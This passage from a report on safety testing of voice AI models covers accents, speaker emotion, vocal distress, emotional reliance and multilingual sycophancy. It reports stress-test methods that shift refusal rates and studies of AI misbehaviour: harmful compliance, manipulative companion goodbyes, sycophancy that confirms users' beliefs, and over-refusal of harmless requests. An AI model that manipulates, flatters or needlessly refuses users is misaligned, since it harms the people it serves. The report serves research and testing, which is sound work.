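The paper calls the first group "natural" accents, but all the voices were synthetic. The first group came from a synthesiser trained on accented English, and the second from voices trained on other languages reading English text. A Japanese synthetic voice reading English may distort it in ways no Japanese person would. The first group is much closer to real speakers, and its rate is only half a percentage point above the 2.02% for American English. The second group's result shows that distorted speech can weaken refusals, but it shouldn't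 count as evidence about people with Japanese accents.

RedVox has recordings of people. Savoldi and colleagues compared answers to 5 native and 13 non-native speakers of English, using all the recordings and not just those they could release. They ranked the outcomes from safe, through safe by accident and controversial, to unsafe, and measured

r = share of pairs with a worse outcome for the non-native speaker − share with a worse outcome for the native speaker,

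where each pair consists of one answer to a speaker from each group. A value of zero means no difference.

Non-native speakers got significantly worse outcomes from six of the eight models, but the effect was negligible in size for three of those six. This is consistent with the paper's description elsewhere of the effect as negligible or not significant in five of the eight. The effect was small for Gemma 4 and Voxtral and medium for GPT-realtime-2 (r = 0.346).

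GPT-realtime-2's result came mostly from misunderstanding. More of its answers to non-native speakers were safe only because it had misunderstood the request, and this scale counts such answers as worse than safe ones. So the accent did not necessarily make the model more likely to give harmful answers. The misunderstanding still matters because some RedVox prompts are about suicide, and someone who needs support gets an irrelevant reply.

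RedVox's result and OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's refusals didn't vary across 27 English voices suggest that real accents have little effect on refusals in English, apart from the misunderstandings they cause. RedVox had only five native speakers, so one unusual voice could shift its result. Neither study tested accents in other languages, such as Hausa spoken with a Yoruba accent.

Other features of a voice can also affect results, but the effects differ between models. In RedVox, men got somewhat worse outcomes than women from GPT-realtime-2, while women got worse outcomes from Phi-4. The other six models showed no significant difference. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measured refusals of requests that only sound harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them in a male voice and 41.8% in a female voice, with the same words and background. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more of them and MiMo-V2-Omni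 refuse fewer. The speaker's emotion also raised some refusal rates and lowered others. A tester who uses a single synthetic voice could therefore get a result several points too high or too low, and can't predict which.

### The people who record harmful requests

Recordings of real speakers would settle several of these questions, but they are hard to get. Only half of the 52 RedVox volunteers agreed to have their recordings released publicly, which cut the dataset from 6,118 entries to 3,414 and left three voices each for French and Spanish. The ranking of the models barely changed (a correlation of 0.98), but the loss matters more for questions about accents or other differences between speakers, which need many voices.

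The volunteers were speech and AI safety researchers who understood the purpose of the work. Savoldi and colleagues limited each person to about 30 to 40 items, encouraged breaks and let people skip any item. In a questionnaire afterwards, the volunteers said they were comfortable, on average, with writing harmful text and even with publishing it. They were much less comfortable with publishing recordings of themselves saying something harmful, and 61.5% felt uncomfortable or very uncomfortable about it.

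In the questionnaire, 56.4% of respondents said that speaking the requests aloud made them feel more personally responsible than writing them, and another 23.1% said it probably did. Many also worried that someone might recognise their voice and connect them with the content (43.6% yes, 17.9% probably). Some mentioned that they needed a private room to speak the requests, which they wouldn't need for typing. The percentages all fit a group of 39 people, so about a quarter of the volunteers probably didn't answer the questionnaire, and their views may differ.

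These concerns are probably stronger in a low-resource language. A listener is more likely to recognise a voice in a small community, and a recording heard out of context could do more damage there. People outside research may also have less reason to trust that a recording of them asking for a gun won't be shared outside the safety test.

Nearly half of the respondents wanted technology that disguises their voices. This would protect them, but it could also remove the accent or hesitation that made a human recording useful. Savoldi and colleagues release the 26 voices only to people who accept a special licence. They would prefer to have developers submit models to a testing platform. The recordings would never leave the platform, so all 52 voices could stay in use, but they had no money to run one.

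## How can testers find emotional harm in voice conversations?

Emotional harm often starts with a request that no one would refuse, and it can depend on tone of voice in a way that the harm in a request for a gun does not. Suppose a user tells a voice assistant that her friends have gone home and asks it to keep talking for a while, and it answers that it will stay as long as she likes. A grader who reads only the transcript will see a polite request and a kind reply, and will miss that she is crying and trying to hide it, and that the assistant is speaking tenderly, like a lover. If she does this every evening for a month and stops calling her friends, no single recording will show that pattern.

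Testers have to test for three problems separately, because a model may pass a test for one and fail the others. A speaker's emotion can change whether a model complies with a harmful request. A model can miss distress that is audible in a speaker's voice but not expressed in their words. A model's warmth can also encourage emotional reliance, romantic attachment or a dangerous belief.

### The same harmful request in six emotions

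*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* compared typed requests with a neutral synthetic voice and also varied the speaker's emotion. The researchers took 520 harmful instructions from a standard English collection and had a synthesiser read them in the style of recordings from CREMA-D, a set of emotional speech by actors. Each instruction had one neutral version, plus angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad versions, each at low, medium and high intensity, for a total of 8,320 clips. The words and the speaker's other characteristics stayed the same. At least three listeners labelled every clip, and the researchers remade any clip whose emotion or intensity the listeners disagreed about.

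Ten speech models answered the requests. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer followed the instruction and contained harmful content. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the models, with the three intensities combined.

| Model | Neutral | Angry | Disgusted | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
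| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.08 | 2.76 | 4.81 | 2.89 | 3.98 | 2.82 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 3.27 | 8.01 | 5.58 | 4.62 | 4.68 | 3.14 |
| SALMONN 7B | 34.23 | 22.31 | 28.08 | 21.73 | 32.18 | 30.19 |
| SALMONN 13B | 72.88 | 70.77 | 81.03 | 72.88 | 71.15 | 72.56 |

Anger more than doubled MiniCPM's rate but cut SALMONN 7B's by about a third. No single emotion was the most dangerous for every model, and two of the ten models did worst with the neutral voice. So emotional speech isn't a general way around safety training, but a tester who uses only a neutral voice may miss the emotion that a particular model handles worst.

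The researchers also used a keyword search to count answers without a standard refusal. An angry voice raised SALMONN 7B's non-refusals from 82.69% to 91.28%, which made the model look more dangerous by this measure even though its unsafe answers fell. The model probably gave more irrelevant answers to the angry voice.

The evidence is limited for the claim in the paper's abstract that medium intensity often poses the greatest risk. The researchers compared intensities only for each model's worst non-neutral emotion, and medium was the riskiest for five of the ten models. Some of the differences were tiny. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to about 12, 18 and 13 of 520 requests in a sad voice at low, medium and high intensity. The clearest difference was at high intensity, where MiniCPM gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of very angry requests, compared with about 3.5% of mildly or moderately angry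 ones.

All ten models are older than GPT-Live, and acted emotion may differ from real emotion. Disgusted clips were also longer than neutral ones (8.35 seconds on average, versus 7.41), so slower speech may explain part of their effect.

### Distress that only the voice reveals

The right response to the crying user depends on the voice, unlike the right response to someone who wants a gun. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied why speech models that can recognise vocal cues such as crying fail to act on them. They worked mainly with Qwen3-Omni in reasoning mode and tested it on VoxSafeBench, the benchmark that included the child with the power drill.

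One of its tasks contains requests spoken in a frightened, angry or sad voice, where the emotion should change the answer. None of Qwen3-Omni's answers took the emotion into account. When the researchers added a short reminder to pay attention to how the speaker sounds, 29.4% did. So the model must have been able to recognise the emotion in many of these cases but didn't use it until reminded.

A reminder is a fragile solution, because it competes with everything else in a product's instructions and may lose influence as a conversation gets longer. ParaBridge instead trains the effect of the reminder into the model:

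1. The model answers a recording without the reminder.
2. The same model, this time with the reminder, goes through that answer and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token.
3. Training moves the probabilities without the reminder closer to those with it.

If the model would begin with "Sure" 90% of the time without the reminder and 30% of the time with it, training lowers the 90%. The quantity that training reduces, averaged over the tokens of the answer, is

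JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m),

where p is the set of probabilities without the reminder, q is the set with it, and m is the average of the two. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the whole expression is zero when the reminder makes no difference. The method needs no examples written or graded by people.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 recordings of requests, all either in a child's voice or with a child in the background. None of the recordings were made for the emotion task, but the model still improved on it.

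| Measure | Original model | Original model with reminder | After ParaBridge, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that took the speaker's emotion into account | 0.0% | 29.4% | 55.6% |
| Average over the VoxSafeBench tasks | 14.6% | 29.0% | 40.3% |
| Rating on EchoMind, a test of empathetic replies (out of 5) | 3.27 | 4.31 | 3.92 |
| False alarms when the voice was neutral | not reported | 10.4% | 7.3% |

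To measure false alarms, the researchers kept the words of the emotional requests but replaced the voice with a neutral one. A model that had only learned to treat those words with caution would react to the neutral voice too. After training, the model still reacted to 7.3% of the neutral voices. This was lower than the rate with the reminder, but higher than the trained model's false-alarm rates for adult voices (2.8%) and for backgrounds without a child (zero). The original model without the reminder presumably had almost no false alarms on emotion, since it never reacted to emotion.

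Whether 7.3% is acceptable depends on how many callers are distressed and how the model reacts to apparent distress. If 50 of 1,000 callers were distressed, a model with these rates would respond properly to about 28 of them and react wrongly to about 70 of the other 950. Those 70 callers would mind being refused an answer far more than being asked whether they were all right.

The gains also faded over a conversation. When a test required remembering a cue until the third turn, the trained model acted on it only 7.9% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the original model with the reminder. That test covered the two child tasks and not emotion, but it suggests that a caller who sobs in the first turn could get an ordinary answer in the third. Another speech model, MiMo-Audio, improved only from 13.8% to 16.5% on emotion. The reminder had helped it less, so training had less to build on.

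### When warmth becomes the problem

A model that responds well to distress may give the user a reason to turn to it again instead of to other people. OpenAI raised this possibility in its 2024 GPT-4o system card, under anthropomorphisation (attributing human qualities to something that isn't human). During early tests, some people spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered such remarks benign but wanted to study how this behaviour might develop over longer periods.

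The card offers several hypotheses about why a voice model might increase emotional reliance, but it doesn't measure reliance. A human-like voice may lead people to trust the model too much. A model that remembers personal details and completes tasks is more useful, which may make it harder to give up. A lonely person might benefit from the company but feel less need for human contact. OpenAI also suggested that the model could change people's manners, because it lets users interrupt whenever they like, which would be rude between people.

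*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) gives examples from companion chatbots. A chatbot called Alaric tended to answer one participant with emotional support and expressions of care, which the researchers thought might reinforce the participant's reliance on the romantic relationship with it. Another participant felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else to talk to. The researchers found emotional dependence together with harm to relationships 25 times, the third most common such combination. This count doesn't show which came first, since people with troubled relationships may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

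Testers can find some of this behaviour in one session. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They received either an ordinary reply or one of five manipulative ones, such as a hint that they were missing out or a plea that the chatbot existed only for them. They then rated how they felt when reading it. A red teamer can run a similar test on a voice assistant by trying to end the call, but has to listen to the reply, because harmless words such as "All right, goodbye" can still sound wounded enough to keep someone on the line.

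Romantic attachment and dangerous beliefs are harder to test this way, because the user's behaviour matters as much as the model's. A tester could express affection a little more strongly in each turn and record when the model begins to return it. For a dangerous belief, the tester could start with a mild suspicion about a neighbour and build up to a plan to confront him. The tester would record whether the model sympathises with the fear or confirms the belief. In speech, the model could confirm it with a gasp or an excited "really?", and a grader reading the transcript would find no false statement.

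OpenAI tests GPT-Live for emotional reliance. Its red teamers started before the model had any safety training, and their early findings led OpenAI to prioritize emotional reliance, along with sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI says later rounds confirmed that its safeguards held up. But on requests from real users, emotional reliance was the lowest-scoring category for both new models, and the mini version scored 0.78, no better than its predecessor.

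These scores grade the model's responses, so they are useful for catching a reply that tells a user she needs nobody else, but they don't measure whether users become dependent. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the card what separates a safe response from an unsafe one in this category, and people may reasonably disagree about how much warmth is too much.

### Four weeks of text or voice

Researchers have to follow users over time to find out what happens to them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss a personal question each day, an impersonal one, or anything they liked. This made nine groups, all told to talk to ChatGPT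 for at least five minutes a day.

Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Emotional dependence included distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people in both voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though the advantage disappeared with heavy use. The revised version reports no significant effect of text or voice. The trial is therefore not good evidence that voice either protects or harms people.

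The original analysis shows how hard such comparisons are. It adjusted for the time people spent with ChatGPT, but the voices had increased that time, making it a post-treatment variable, as comprehension was earlier. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. An adjusted comparison matches someone who spoke for six minutes a day with someone who typed for six minutes. Six minutes is about average in the engaging-voice group but well above average in the text group, so the two people may differ in how attached they were to the chatbot.

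In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. In the first version, this held for all four measures. Because participants were not assigned an amount of use, these results don't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. Long conversations may make people lonelier, but people who are already lonely may also talk for longer, or something else, such as a bad month, may cause both.

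The trial has other limits. No group went without a chatbot, so a change that all groups shared could have come from the season or the holidays. The researchers first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so they could have missed any that developed in the first few days. The engaging voice also came with different wording, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the sound from the effect of the words. The average participant spent 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, little more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes.

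### Real users and their choice of voice

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, combined the trial with data from ordinary use. They built 25 classifiers to detect signs of affective content. Each uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user is seeking support or the assistant uses a pet name. In nearly 400,000 conversations from late 2024, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones.

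In the trial, by contrast, typed conversations had the most emotional signs. The most likely explanation is that in ordinary use, people who want company choose to speak, whereas the trial assigned participants to speak or type. Participants may also have revealed more by typing because no one nearby could overhear. In ordinary use, the older voice mode, which chained separate models, triggered the classifiers slightly more often than the speech model did. So the speech model's more natural technology doesn't seem to be what made voice conversations more emotional.

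The classifiers read English transcripts, so they would miss the tears in the opening example. A single flagged message was enough to flag a whole conversation, so long conversations were more likely to be flagged. Despite these limits, Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. This matters for testing because an average over all users can look reassuring even if those few are in trouble.

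The trial also used classifiers to compare the model's behaviour in text and voice. They flagged the engaging voice for ignoring the user's boundaries in 14.2% of messages, compared with 3.2% for text, though Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice may simply have cut people off before they finished. They rated 47.4% of text messages as empathetic, compared with 42.7% for the engaging voice and 28.5% for the neutral one. Despite these large differences in behaviour, the revised paper found no significant difference in how people fared. Testers therefore can't assume that a warmer model will create more dependence, at least over a month of light use.

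### What a longer test needs

A single-session test can miss reliance even if the tester grades every reply correctly. "I'm here whenever you need me" is a kind thing to say to a user after a bad day. It becomes a problem if she has heard it on thirty evenings and has stopped ringing her sister. Her sister doesn't appear in the conversation, so the tester needs information about the user's life.

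A longer test needs a group that doesn't use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, while the other played word games such as Wordle. The researchers waited until the end to ask whether they could collect the conversations, so that people would talk naturally. They also asked participants not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive. This protected the participants but discouraged the conversations in which emotional reliance is most likely to develop.

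Testers should take the first measurement before the first conversation and the last one some time after access ends. Poor sleep or distress without the assistant is better evidence of dependence than long conversations, which may only mean that people enjoy it. Testers should also ask whom people would turn to with a problem. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) uses data from the MIT and OpenAI trial and concludes that such support shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it. In the group that could talk about anything, 9.6% of conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the group with personal topics. A test of typical use may therefore include few of the emotional support conversations it is meant to study.

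Detecting rare harm requires many participants. Suppose 1% of people who type to a chatbot become seriously dependent on it, and speaking to it doubles the rate to 2%. The MIT and OpenAI trial had about 327 people in each text or voice group, so there would be about three cases with text and seven with a voice, too few to tell the rates apart. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 2,300 people per group, by a standard calculation. Recruiting people who already use voice assistants heavily would reduce the number needed, but the result would apply only to them.

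Researchers also have to intervene if a participant gets worse. They need rules for ending a person's participation and a clinician who can help. These safeguards will unavoidably reduce the harm they are trying to measure.

Companies replace their models so often that the results of a three-month trial may apply to a model that is no longer in use. As a compromise, testers can use long trials to learn which behaviours come before dependence, then check each new model for those behaviours in shorter tests. Simulated users could take part in these shorter tests, returning to the model over thirty imaginary days with its memory switched on. This could show whether the model becomes more intimate over time or stops mentioning the user's friends, but not how those changes affect a real person.

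### Agreement in 38 languages

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. It matters here because a person with a dangerous belief may come to rely on an assistant that confirms it. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models in 38 languages, using text only. The test covered 33 topics, from entertainment to political ideology and illegal activities, with 150 machine-translated prompts per topic in each language. Two fluent volunteers per language reviewed the translations.

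The models didn't write answers. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one completion that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which the model found more probable. The score of a completion y after a prompt x is

S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x, earlier tokens),

where N is the number of tokens in y and tᵢ is the i-th token. Dividing by N prevents the shorter completion from winning just because it is short. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing completion scored higher.

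| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 "zero-shot" languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

"Zero-shot" languages here are those almost absent from the usual training in following instructions, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The low-resource group includes Hindi, which other schemes rank higher. The gap between the high-resource and zero-shot languages was similar on dangerous and neutral topics, though it was larger on dangerous topics for four of the six models. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to give extra protection where it matters most.

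Much of this pattern could arise because models don't understand the prompts. A model that understands neither completion has to guess, and guessing gives a sycophancy rate of about 50%. Suppose a model agrees with 25% of the prompts it understands and understands 40% of the prompts in Lao. Its rate in Lao would be 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 40%, even though its rate on prompts it understands hadn't changed. The gap would also be about the same for every topic. Guessing can't explain why some models agreed with over 70% of prompts on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. A fixed preference for the wording of one completion might explain those rates, and a comprehension check would help testers find out whether it does.

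The researchers also found that in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy was higher in languages where the tokenizer splits words into more pieces. They overstate the results for Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 by calling them causal evidence that safety depends on vocabulary. Sarvam-M, for example, has both a tokenizer and training data suited to Indian languages, so either could explain why it does well in them.

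This is evidence that agreement may vary by language in small text models. It doesn't show how a voice assistant would respond to a frightened person over several turns, or how a model would treat beliefs that are common in only one place.

### The same feeling in another language

Testing for emotional harm and testing across languages can each miss problems that involve both. In French, an assistant that switches from *vous* to *tu* has become more familiar, but an English translation uses "you" for both. Hindi speakers commonly address a stranger as "brother", which a grader working from English might mistake for a claim of closeness. The examples in the pet-name classifier that Phang and colleagues used are "honey", "sweetie" and "baby". Translations of those words would be a poor guide to intimacy in French or Hindi.

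Expressions of distress vary too. Onuoha and colleagues warned that people often speak of suicide in idioms that a translated prompt won't contain. Tone may be no easier to translate. A raised voice can signal anger, but in some families it is normal at dinner, and in Yoruba and Mandarin pitch also distinguishes words. A tester who copies an American actor's emotional tone onto Yoruba speech may produce something no Yoruba speaker would recognise as sadness.

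The voice studies described here cover few languages. The speaker-emotion study used English prompts, and the classifiers applied to ordinary ChatGPT use analysed only English conversations. Fang and colleagues warn that their trial may not represent people outside the United States or who don't speak English. ParaBridge comes closest to a multilingual test of emotional harm in speech, but it covers only Chinese and English, and its researchers say they haven't validated it in other languages. OpenAI's red teamers tested GPT-Live "across languages" and covered emotional reliance, but the company published no results by language.

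A better test would give speakers a situation instead of a script. Native speakers of Hausa, for example, could record what they would say to an assistant after a bereavement, using the same words twice, once sounding distressed and once sounding calm. Other native speakers would rate how distressed each recording sounded without knowing which was which. The model's replies would go to listeners who could judge whether the tone was comforting, cold or too intimate for a stranger.

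Suppose the model offers support in 50% of the distressed English recordings and 5% of the calm ones, while in Hausa it does so in 20% of the distressed recordings and 5% of the calm ones. Distress then raises the rate of support by 45 percentage points in English but only 15 in Hausa. If listeners recognised the distress equally well in both languages, the model is probably missing it in Hausa. If they didn't, testers need to improve the recordings before they can attribute the gap to the model.
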